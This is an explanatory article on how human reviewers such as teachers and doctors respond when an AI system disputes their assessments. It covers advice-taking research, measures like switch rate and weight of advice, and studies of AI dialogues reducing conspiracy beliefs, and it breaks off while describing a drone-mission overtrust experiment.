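# How human reviewers respond when an AI system disputes their assessments

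## What it means for an AI to dispute a reviewer's assessment

Teachers, journal referees, radiologists and people who rate chatbot answers assess things as part of their job, and AI systems can now produce a second assessment of the same essay, manuscript, scan or answer. When the two assessments differ, the person has to decide how to respond.

A history teacher gives a pupil's essay on the Suez Canal 12 marks out of 20. An AI system given the same essay and mark scheme marks it at 14 and sends the teacher a note that her grade is two marks too low. The teacher is the reviewer, the person whose job is to assess the work. Her 12 is the initial assessment, the judgement she formed before seeing the system's view. This is a dispute because the system's stated view contradicts hers. There would be no dispute if the system had also given the essay 12, or if it had supplied its 14 before she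 read the essay.

### Checkable, judgement and value disputes

A two-mark gap can have different causes. Suppose the teacher struck out the pupil's statement that the canal opened in 1869 and took off a mark, and the AI defends the date in its note. She can look up the date and will find that the pupil was right. This is a checkable dispute, meaning that evidence available to the reviewer could settle it.

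Now suppose the teacher and the AI disagree about a paragraph on Britain's occupation of Egypt rather than a date. The mark scheme separates "developed" arguments from "limited" ones. The teacher thinks the paragraph is limited, the AI rates it as developed in its note, and they can't settle the question by looking it up. In a judgement dispute like this one, both sides accept the same facts but weigh them differently, and competent people could agree with either.

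Or perhaps the teacher took marks off for clumsy English, and the objection in the note is that the pupil has spoken the language for only two years and should not lose marks in history for it. This is a value dispute, a disagreement over what is right, fair or important. The teacher may know the pupil's background and still think that clear writing should count towards a history grade.

Exam boards in England have used a similar division for years in disputes between people. Ofqual's *Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* (2016) sets out the exams regulator's steps for reviewing marks in GCSEs, which pupils take at about sixteen. The reviewer first looks for administrative errors, such as an unmarked answer, and then considers the type of task. If the task allows only right and wrong marks, the reviewer corrects a wrong one. If it calls for academic judgement, Ofqual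 accepts that two examiners can give the same answer different marks without either making a mistake, so the reviewer must leave a reasonable mark alone even if they would have given a different one. The reviewer starts from the challenged mark and does not ask whether the school's preferred mark would be better. A school's *Post Results Services and Appeals Policy* (2026) still lists the same grounds and describes an unreasonable mark as one that "no reasonable examiner could properly have awarded".

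By that standard, the pupil gets her mark back for 1869, while the teacher's "limited" stands unless it is so harsh that no competent colleague would defend it. The process has no separate step for disputes about values, and Ofqual generally expects exam boards to deal with problems in the mark scheme itself outside review and appeal. But the protection for reasonable marks is itself based on a value judgement, because Ofqual thinks it unfair for pupils who request a review to gain an advantage over those who don't.

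Many real disputes mix the three kinds. One of the two missing marks may come from the date and the other from the paragraph on Egypt. Then "14" is neither right nor wrong as a whole, and a teacher who concedes the date but keeps her view of the paragraph ends on 13. Her view of the paragraph may also depend on how much weight she gives the clumsy English. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of human–AI conflict that separates disagreements over formal analysis from disagreements over narrative, but they acknowledge that the two kinds of reasoning are often mixed in practice. In their example, a parole board considers a story about the life an offender will lead after release, and may also be influenced by a statistical estimate of reoffending.

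Even trained examiners with written rules have trouble distinguishing marking errors from differences of opinion. *Making a mark* (2014), by the exam regulator Ofqual, attributed most re-grades near a grade boundary to an appeals system that ranked a second, usually senior, examiner's judgement above the original one, so that one defensible mark replaced another. Ofqual changed the rules in 2016 so that reviewers could correct only errors. Its *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) reports that, in a sample of marks that reviewers changed under the new rules, a clear majority of the decisions followed the rules, though in a small number of cases the reviewer had changed a mark that contained no error. However, in Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes*, the regulator complained that exam boards had not done enough to end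 the old practices. A teacher working alone with a short note from an AI system has much less guidance than these examiners had.

### What the reviewer can do

Faced with the note, the teacher has five broad responses open to her.

| Response | Final mark | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the AI's view | 14 | Perhaps her reading of the essay, perhaps only the number |
| Move part of the way | Between 12 and 14 | She treats both views as evidence |
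| Hold her view | 12 | Nothing |
| Hold it with more or less confidence | 12 | How readily she would give way to a further objection |
| Downgrade the AI | Usually 12 | How much attention she pays to its next objection |

A teacher who keeps an essay's mark at 12 after an AI disputes it may be as confident in the mark as before, may have become more or less confident, or may have come to trust the AI less. Someone who looks only at final marks can't tell whether the teacher reread the essay and kept the mark or has stopped reading the AI's notes.

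An objection could leave her more confident, and something like this happens in experiments. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews the research on advice-taking, describes a study by Moussaïd and colleagues (2013) in which people answered questions, saw another person's answer and could then revise their own. When the other answer was close to theirs, they kept their own and became more confident in it. When it was moderately different, they moved towards it, and when it was very different, they mostly ignored it. A teacher might well read 14 out of 20 as rough agreement with her 12. In some other experiments people also gave distant advice less weight, but in at least one they gave it more.

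Lowering their opinion of the AI is the reviewers' longest-lasting response, because it carries over to later disputes. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If the same holds for AI systems, one foolish objection about a date could harm the system's reputation more than one good objection improves it. Matthews and colleagues draw a similar warning from research on older kinds of automation, where operators commonly resolved a conflict by neglecting the system and relying on their own judgement. Operators avoid the argument this way, but they lose the benefit of the system in cases where its assessment was better than theirs.

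### Why people favour their own estimate

Psychologists have studied a simple numerical version of the teacher's problem since the 1990s. A participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate of it, and then gives a final answer. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moves toward the adviser's estimate as a share of the distance between the two original estimates.

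In the first experiment in Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), thirty students dated fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, with a small bonus for each answer of better than average accuracy. They then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's, and could revise. On average they moved 27% of the way toward the other answer, and 28 of the 30 gave their own answers more weight than the advice, though the advisers were similar students and, if anything, slightly more accurate. Applied to the essay, 27% would take the teacher from 12 to about 12.5. But individual answers varied widely. Students moved little or not at all in 58% of them, most or all of the way in 22%, and somewhere near the middle in 20%.

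Egocentric discounting is giving one's own opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else. Yaniv and Kleinberger reported it in 2000, and it was an established finding by the time Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed the literature in *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006). Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 later studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (2023) and found that people making numerical estimates move about a third of the way toward the advice on average. They found weaker evidence of discounting when people choose between options, as in betting games or maths problems. This matters here because many reviewers do not give a number, and a referee who must accept or reject a paper cannot move partway.

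The students in Yaniv's experiment got most of the benefit of a second opinion even though they discounted it. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 once they had seen the advice. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight for the advice would have been 0.44, but adding the shortfall to the weight it received in every answer would have cut the error by only a few per cent more, too little to distinguish from chance. *Context of advice* points out that equal weighting is correct only when the adviser and the person taking the advice are equally reliable. A teacher who gives little weight to a system that marks badly is therefore behaving sensibly.

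There are two main explanations for egocentric discounting. Yaniv argues that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but mostly don't know the adviser's. The teacher remembers the thin conclusion and muddled second page that led her to give a 12, but she has only a number and a short note from the AI. The rival explanation is that people overrate themselves, much as drivers on average rate themselves above average.

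Neither account fits all the evidence. *Context of advice* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped the labels on people's own estimates and the adviser's. People still favoured the number labelled as their own, although their own reasons supported the other one. This is hard to reconcile with Yaniv's account. The overrating account is hard to reconcile with the findings of Soll and Mannes (2011), who recorded how people rated their ability against the adviser's. Even if those ratings were accurate, people gave the advice less weight than the ratings justified.

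If reviewers discount an AI system's objection because they cannot see the reasons for it, supplying those reasons should get the system a fairer hearing, but this will help less if reviewers discount it because they overrate their own judgment. *Context of advice* concludes that no explanation for this discounting has survived testing. It suggests that some wariness is a reasonable default, since advisers can have their own interests, take less care over the problem or fail to make themselves understood.

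Nearly all of this research concerns advice from people. When the adviser is a machine, two further tendencies have opposite effects. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight because an algorithm produced it. In a stock-forecasting study by Önkal and colleagues (2009), for example, participants gave identical forecasts less weight when told they came from a statistical model rather than a human expert. Algorithm aversion leads to under-reliance, in which the reviewer rejects the AI's view when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement. It leads to over-reliance, in which the reviewer adopts the AI's view when it is wrong.

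### A position to defend

When an AI disputes a reviewer's assessment, it challenges a judgment she has already made. If a teacher has given an essay a 12 and the AI disagrees, it is in effect telling her that she made a mistake. People often get AI advice earlier, before they have made up their minds. A teacher who asks for a suggested grade before reading the essay has no grade of her own to revise.

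Having already formed an opinion measurably affects how people use advice, even when little is at stake. Kämmer and colleagues report that participants who had made no estimate of their own ended up closer to the adviser's number than those who had. In one study, some participants saw the advice before they were asked to form an independent opinion. They adjusted away from the advice and ended up further from it than participants who had formed their opinion first. Many experiments also give people advice they didn't ask for, which Kämmer and colleagues list as a possible reason people are reluctant to use it. An AI system that disputes a finished grade will often be giving unrequested advice too.

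Yaniv's students had very little to defend when they typed their answers into a computer in private. Yaniv notes that they largely lacked serious consequences for being inconsistent, a need to justify the decision to others, past mistakes to admit, and face to save. A teacher who has given an essay a 12 and signed the report may face all of these, along with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. She may also take the objection personally. Matthews and colleagues note that in human teams, a disagreement about the task can turn into a quarrel when someone hears it as personal criticism. They expect the same with AI systems that seem humanlike, though they describe the evidence so far as limited.

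Such pressures should make a working reviewer harder to persuade than a student guessing at dates. But a working reviewer also has a reason to give way, because following advice shares responsibility for the result. A teacher who expects parents to complain, for example, may be glad to point to a second opinion. The laboratory figure of about a third is therefore a poor guide to how far a working reviewer will change her assessment.

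## How to measure a reviewer's response

Measuring how far a reviewer changes her assessment requires a record of what it was before she saw the AI's. Some studies of AI advice don't have this record. Their results can still be useful, but they don't measure how reviewers respond to a dispute.

### Three study designs

A reviewer-first design works like Yaniv's experiment with the history questions. The reviewer answers, sees the AI's answer and can then revise. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical AI version. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22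 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used a similar sequence. But 20 of the 22 tested novices, so the design has rarely been used with working reviewers.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes a version in which participants saw the model's advice only when it contradicted them. The researchers had first tried the task on ten students, and none changed an answer that the model agreed with. Showing only contradictory advice saves time, but participants learn that any advice they receive is an objection, whereas a teacher whose system usually agrees with her has no reason to expect one.

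In an AI-first design, the reviewer sees the AI's verdict together with the work and accepts or corrects it. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants saw an image below a line such as "AI: Fractured" and pressed one key to agree or another to disagree. When a participant agrees, researchers can't tell whether the AI persuaded them or they would have reached the same verdict anyway.

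*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the reviewer-first group 65%. That gap is modest, comes from few radiologists and shows only the average effect of when they saw the flags. The reviewer-first design could also measure how often radiologists changed their answers after seeing the flags, which the AI-first design could not. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to 5% of those that had first differed from the AI's.

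Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. A reviewer in an AI-first study is closer to the second case, so her willingness to agree with the AI is weak evidence of what she would do if it disputed a mark she had already given.

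In a label design, everyone receives the same verdict, but the researchers tell some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person, which isolates the effect of the source. In *Do as AI say*, human experts wrote all the advice on a set of chest X-rays, and some of it carried an AI label. Radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice lower, yet wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated AI-labelled advice higher. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* thought less of advice from ChatGPT when they knew where it came from. An AI label can therefore raise or lower ratings, and *Do as AI say* shows that ratings are a poor guide to what people do with the advice.

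Researchers can combine a label with a before-and-after measurement. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people debated a conspiracy belief with the same chatbot, labeled as either a human or an AI. Confidence in the belief fell by about 14 points more than in a control group when the chatbot was labeled human, and by about 8 points more when it was labeled AI. A study that only compared the labels would have found the 6-point difference but not that both debates reduced belief.

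Only the reviewer-first design measures how reviewers respond when an AI disputes their assessments. A finding about "AI advice" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three designs produced it.

### Switch rate and weight of advice

For categorical answers, the simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of disputes in which the reviewer adopts the AI's answer. Papers use different denominators, which can change the result greatly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the number of switches by the number of decisions on which the participant and the system first disagreed, while Raees and Papangelis describe a "switch fraction" as a share of decisions generally. In an experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, advice from a person or an algorithm contradicted participants on 36% of trials, and they reversed their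 choice on 30% of those, or 11% of all trials.

A third measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. It includes cases where the reviewer would have agreed with the AI anyway, so it can be high even if the AI had no influence.

For numerical assessments, the weight of advice has a simple formula:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

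Suppose a teacher gives an essay 60 out of 100, the AI advises 80, and she settles on 66. She has moved 6 of the 20 marks towards the AI's score, so the weight of advice is 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.37 when researchers described the adviser in neutral terms. The average was higher when the description suggested a good adviser and lower when it suggested a poor one.

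The weight can be hard to interpret when the two first estimates are close. If the AI had advised 61 and the teacher had ended on 63, the weight would be 3, and if their first estimates had been equal, it would be undefined. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice. A study needs rules for handling these cases and for averaging the weights. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports both an average across participants and a pooled estimate, which gives more influence to cases with a large gap. If the teacher closes 6 marks of a 20-mark gap on one essay and all of a 2-mark gap on another, her average weight is 0.65, but the pooled estimate is 0.31.

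Even a carefully calculated mean may not describe any individual reviewer. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten teachers who each move 30% of the way, or from three who adopt the AI's mark and seven who ignore it. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) shows that such clusters at 0 and 1 are typical, as they were among Yaniv's students, and that the zeros lower the mean considerably. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. For someone running a review process, the share of reviewers who don't move at all is often more useful than the mean, because those reviewers may not have considered the objection.

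### Right or wrong, switched or held

Neither measure shows whether the reviewer responded well. A high switch rate is good if the AI is usually right in disputes and bad if it is usually wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes of a dispute in which one side is right.

| | Reviewer switches | Reviewer holds |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer wrong | Correct switch | Under-reliance |
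| AI wrong, reviewer right | Over-reliance | Correct hold |

A hospital study by Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, has enough detail to fill in most of this table. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul, from junior trainees to professors, each assessed 100 ear images, with the main task of choosing between chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, with an AI's diagnosis to consult. Of the 1,300 assessments, 499 were disputes, in which the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of them, a switch rate of 79%, though professors accepted it less often than trainees.

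| Response to the dispute | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 379 | 16 | 395 |
| Rejected it | 33 | 71 | 104 |
| Total | 412 | 87 | 499 |

In the 379 cases, the doctor correctly switched to the AI's diagnosis. In the 16, the doctor switched to a wrong diagnosis from the AI, although at most 13 of these doctors had started with the right one. Both the doctor and the AI could be wrong because there were three diagnoses to choose from, and in 14 of the 104 rejections the doctor switched to the third. In the 33, the doctor was right to reject the AI's diagnosis. Most of the 71 are under-reliance, meaning that the doctor rejected a correct diagnosis from the AI. Yi and colleagues don't report how often the AI was right in these 71 cases, but it misread only five of the 100 images, and the other published totals are consistent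 with it being right in 64 to 69 of them.

It follows that the doctors accepted about 85% of the AI's right diagnoses in disputes and about 30% of its wrong ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. They ended up right in 412 disputes but would have been right in at least 443 if they had always accepted the AI's diagnosis, so they rejected it too often. Someone who saw only the 79% acceptance rate might have worried instead that the doctors gave in too easily.

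The study is an imperfect example of a reviewer-first design, however, because after three months the doctors may well have forgotten their initial diagnoses, so the AI may not have been contradicting anything they still believed. This may be one reason they switched so much more often than the veterinary radiologists, who saw the AI's flags right after committing to an assessment and switched 5% of the time. Another is that the ear doctors had far more to gain from switching, since their initial diagnoses were right 64% of the time and the AI's were right 95% of the time, while the gap in the veterinary study was only a few percentage points.

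### When switching is right

A reviewer in a dispute doesn't know which row of the four-outcome table applies, but she can estimate the odds of each row if she knows roughly how accurate she and the AI are.

Take a yes/no question, such as whether a bone is broken. The reviewer is right with probability a and the AI with probability b, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. With only two possible answers, exactly one side of any dispute is right. The chance that the AI is right and the reviewer wrong is b(1 − a), and the chance of the reverse is a(1 − b). So, given that they disagree:

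chance that the AI is right = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

Suppose the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Over 1,000 scans, one would expect only the AI to be right on 180 and only the reviewer to be right on 80. They would then disagree on 260 scans, and the AI would be right on 69% of those. If the reviewer were right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, the AI would be right in only 31% of disputes.

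The result is above 50% whenever the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. A reviewer with no other evidence should therefore switch in every dispute with a more accurate AI and in none with a less accurate one. She should not aim for a switch rate of 69%, because switching in a random 69% of disputes would make her right in 57% of them, while always switching would make her right in 69%. Usually, though, she has other evidence, such as a fracture line she can point to, and she can do better than 69% by keeping her assessment when that evidence is strong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the best possible combination of the human's information and the AI's as its benchmark, which is another reason to record the human's prediction before the AI's appears.

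The accuracies also have to be measured on the kind of case in dispute. The AI in the veterinary study was right on 94% of findings, but most findings on the list were absent from most dogs. Only 52% of the findings it flagged were present. A radiologist who disagrees with a flag should therefore start from a 52% chance that the finding is present.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since a reviewer and an AI may both struggle with the same blurred scans. If the accuracies stay at 80% and 90% but the reviewer makes all 100 of the AI's errors plus 100 of her own, they disagree on only 100 scans, and the AI is right on all of them. Shared errors don't change which side to favour, but they make the formula understate how strongly. They also make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, the reviewer and the AI agree on 740 scans and are both wrong on 20 of those,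 or about 3%. With complete overlap, they agree on 900 and are both wrong on 100, or about 11%, and no dispute draws attention to those errors.

The middle-ear study offers a rough check of the formula, which predicts that an AI with 95% accuracy will be right in 91% of its disputes with doctors whose accuracy is 64%. The study's published totals imply 89% or 90%. The doctors' initial diagnoses were about as accurate on the images that the AI misread as on the rest, so the AI's errors and the doctors' errors look close to independent in this study. But the AI misread only five images, and Yi and colleagues had left out every image on which their two expert annotators disagreed, which may have removed the hard cases where errors overlap.

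Numerical answers need a different test, because an estimate can be wrong and still be an improvement. If the true value is 100, a reviewer who moves from 60 to an AI's 80 has halved her error. For estimation tasks, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts such a move as good reliance. It does not count a switch from one wrong answer to another on multiple-choice questions, where every wrong option is equally wrong.

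Value disputes have no such benchmark. Without a right answer, there are no errors to count, and so no a or b to put in the formula. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the related point that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. If a teacher restores the marks she took off for clumsy English, a researcher can record that she switched but can't call it over-reliance. Judgement disputes are in between, because researchers can use a panel's majority view as a proxy for the truth. Fogliato and colleagues did this with 10 to 13 radiologists for each image. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the radiologists agreed only weakly. "Accuracy" then partly means agreeing with the majority, and a defensible minority opinion counts as a mistake.

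### Changes that the measures misread

People sometimes change their assessments even without an AI's input. In the middle-ear study, 46 diagnoses went from right to wrong between the two readings, and in 33 of those cases the AI had agreed with the doctor's original, correct diagnosis. Yi and colleagues attributed these changes to doctors' ordinary inconsistency over the three months. But the same inconsistency must have also moved some diagnoses towards the AI's, which the study counted as acceptances. A control group that read the images twice without the AI would have shown how many such changes to expect. A field trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR made a similar comparison between reviewers who received AI feedback and reviewers who did not.

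Control groups can also show where advice has no effect. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* reports an experiment in Japan on moral dilemmas in which one person's death would save five. Some participants received no advice, and they split roughly in half on one version of the dilemma. Advice changed people's answers to that version. It had no effect when saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge, which most people rejected even without advice.

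A reviewer's confidence sometimes changes even when their answer doesn't. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians decided whether to give patients fluids or vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One said that the AI's recommendation had made them think harder about starting vasopressors, but they kept to their original plan. The switch rate would not record this change, but asking for confidence before and after the advice, as in *More Isn't Always Better*, would. Confidence needs a baseline too, because people in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, who were making assessments related to the 2024 Olympics, felt more confident after receiving any extra information, and slightly more so when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than an expert.

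Asking reviewers whether the AI would change their minds takes less effort than measuring whether it does, but the answers are a poor substitute. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, put this question to 12 radiographers who write diagnoses from X-rays as part of their job. In 216 responses, they said twice that they would change their diagnosis and 35 times that they might. These low counts don't necessarily show stubbornness, because the radiographers fully agreed with the AI in 147 of the 216 cases and so had no reason to change. Their answers were also predictions of their own behaviour. How much they trusted the AI had no detectable relationship with how willing they said they were to switch, so a trust questionnaire would not have been a good substitute either.

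People can misjudge how much something has already influenced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants worked with several algorithms, including an accurate one and a biased one, and then said how much each had influenced them. They reported more influence from the accurate algorithm, but the biased one had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. A reviewer who says that an AI's objections made no difference to her marking may be sincere but wrong, so her marks before and after the objections would be better evidence.

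## Disputes over facts that can be checked

A teacher who marks 1869 wrong as the year the Suez Canal opened can settle the AI's objection by looking up the date. Admitting the mistake does her little harm, since getting a date wrong is almost no evidence of how well she judges an argument. It also doesn't matter whether the objection came from an AI, the pupil or the head of department. By contrast, participants in a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, often questioned whether a robot had any moral authority to advise them.

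Reviewers should therefore accept an AI system's objection most readily when they can check it. Research on how groups solve problems mostly supports this, but also shows that a correct answer can fail to persuade people.

### When the right answer wins in a group

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished between intellective and judgemental tasks. An intellective task, such as a sum, has a correct answer that one person can demonstrate to the others. A judgemental task, such as ranking paintings, has no such answer. Many tasks fall between the two.

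When a group works on a maths or logic problem, one member who understands the answer can often persuade the rest. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of university course notes, limits this "truth wins" pattern to insight problems, where people see the answer suddenly. On other tasks that have a correct answer, according to the notes, groups tend to accept it once at least two members have reached it. An AI that disputes one reviewer's assessment has no one else supporting its answer, so it may not persuade the reviewer even when it is right, unless it can make the answer obvious.

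Laughlin and a colleague set out four conditions for showing a group that an answer is correct. The group must agree on the system within which the answer is correct, such as the rules of arithmetic, and must have enough information to reach it. Members who didn't find the answer must know enough to recognise it. The member who did find it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. The dispute over the date of the canal easily meets all four. An AI's correction to a proof in a maths paper may fail the third condition if the referee works in a neighbouring field and can't follow it. The referee then has to decide whether to trust the AI, even though the dispute has a right answer.

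Showing that an answer is wrong is also easier than showing that another is right. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with people working alone on problems that required finding a hidden rule. *Group deliberation* gives examples of such rules for playing cards, including "8s only" and "even Diamonds and odd Hearts". The groups did as well as the second-best individuals at finding correct rules, and as well as the best individuals at rejecting rules that the evidence ruled out.

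An AI can show a teacher that 1869 is not an error in an essay far more easily than it can show her that the essay deserves 14 out of 20. The same difference arises in a card game where players try to work out a hidden rule. If someone proposes "8s only" and a four turns out to fit the rule, anyone can point to the four to show that the proposal is wrong. But if "all diamonds" and "even diamonds" both fit every card so far, nobody can demonstrate which is correct.

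A demonstrable answer helps a group because members don't have to work out whom to believe. In Niccum's (2022) report on research into teams, *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, the business professor Nate Meikle says that people struggle to identify the right person to listen to and may care more about pleasing their boss than getting the right answer.

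However, demonstrability doesn't always remove bias. *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (2011) examined decisions in which no group member had enough information to identify the best option alone. People tended to rate information higher when it supported the option they already preferred. Demonstrability reduced this bias only when people didn't know the other members' preferences. A reviewer in a dispute always knows which answer the AI favours, so she may be slower to accept its evidence than the maths and logic experiments suggest.

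### Facts against firmly held beliefs

Evidence is less likely to change someone's mind about a conspiracy theory than about a date in an essay. Many psychologists have argued that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy needs such as certainty or control, and that facts will therefore do little to change their minds.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this in two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had a three-round conversation with the AI, lasting about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the AI argued against the theory and responded to the participant's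 reasons. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Both groups then rated the sentence again. This is a reviewer-first design because participants gave their first rating before the conversation.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change at either follow-up. The result held even if they assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief. A professional fact-checker they hired examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

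Most believers still leaned towards the theory after talking to the AI. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. If the AI's position counts as 0, the treatment groups moved about 21% and 19% of the way towards it, a weight of advice of roughly 0.2. The average in ordinary estimation experiments is about a third, but people usually care much less about those estimates. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton argued that people still had the needs that drew them to the theories.

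Conceding a fact can be hard when other beliefs depend on it. Among participants who called the theory extremely important to their understanding of the world, the effect was only about 6 points. A teacher who has misremembered a date has less at stake than these participants, but a historian whose published argument depends on the date may have more.

Besides presenting facts, the AI in these conversations was friendly, wrote long messages and could answer objections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in *Just the Facts*. In their first experiment, they assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the procedure, including the six below.

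| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI informs but doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warn that the AI will try to change participants' minds | 9.1 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. The AI still told participants the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. *Just the facts*, an earlier preprint, had reported no effect when the AI didn't use evidence. The newer figure is small but above zero, though some of it may not be due to persuasion, because belief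 also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so friendliness or length may still have had a smaller effect. The version without facts also left out the sources and most of the reasoning, so the effects of facts, sources and reasoning can't be separated. But the results fit participants' own explanations, as those who changed their minds mostly credited the facts and logic.

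In the second experiment, 903 believers either had the standard conversation, read a single message tailored to their belief, or discussed an unrelated topic. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. This matters for reviewers because a disputed grade will often come with one short note and no chance to argue with the AI.

The source of the facts seems to matter less than the facts themselves. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the AI's arguments reduced belief by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The evidence is mixed, though, since the health-related study with human and AI labels found a gap of about 6 points between them. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated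 with a further fall in belief of about 2 points, but belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people with relatively low trust.

An AI has less evidence to cite soon after an event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran similar conversations within eleven days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than after an unrelated conversation. After the Trump shooting, when little was publicly known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising people to be cautious until more was known. The smaller effect would be expected if the AI persuades people mainly through demonstrable facts, although the participants and theories also differed.

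Some participants in these experiments read a list of the known facts instead of talking to the AI. The list reduced belief by only about one point more than an unrelated conversation did. A general list may not address a believer's own reasons, and a reviewer could have the same problem with a general source. If the teacher struck out 1869 because she was thinking of the year construction began, a sentence giving both dates would help her more than a long history of the canal.

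### Checkable and checked

The people in these conversations probably verified little of the evidence they saw, because they were taking a short online survey and the AI supplied both the facts and the argument. Nearly all its claims were true, so believing them brought people closer to the truth. Costello and colleagues warned in 2024 that similar systems could also persuade people of falsehoods. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

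A reviewer has checked a disputed fact only if she has examined evidence that could settle it. If she accepts the AI's answer without doing so, she is relying on the AI's accuracy, just as she would if no such evidence were available.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied how people respond when a robot disputes their judgement and they can no longer check the evidence. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Half were marked with a tick for enemies and half with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers ran the experiment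 with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 people online.

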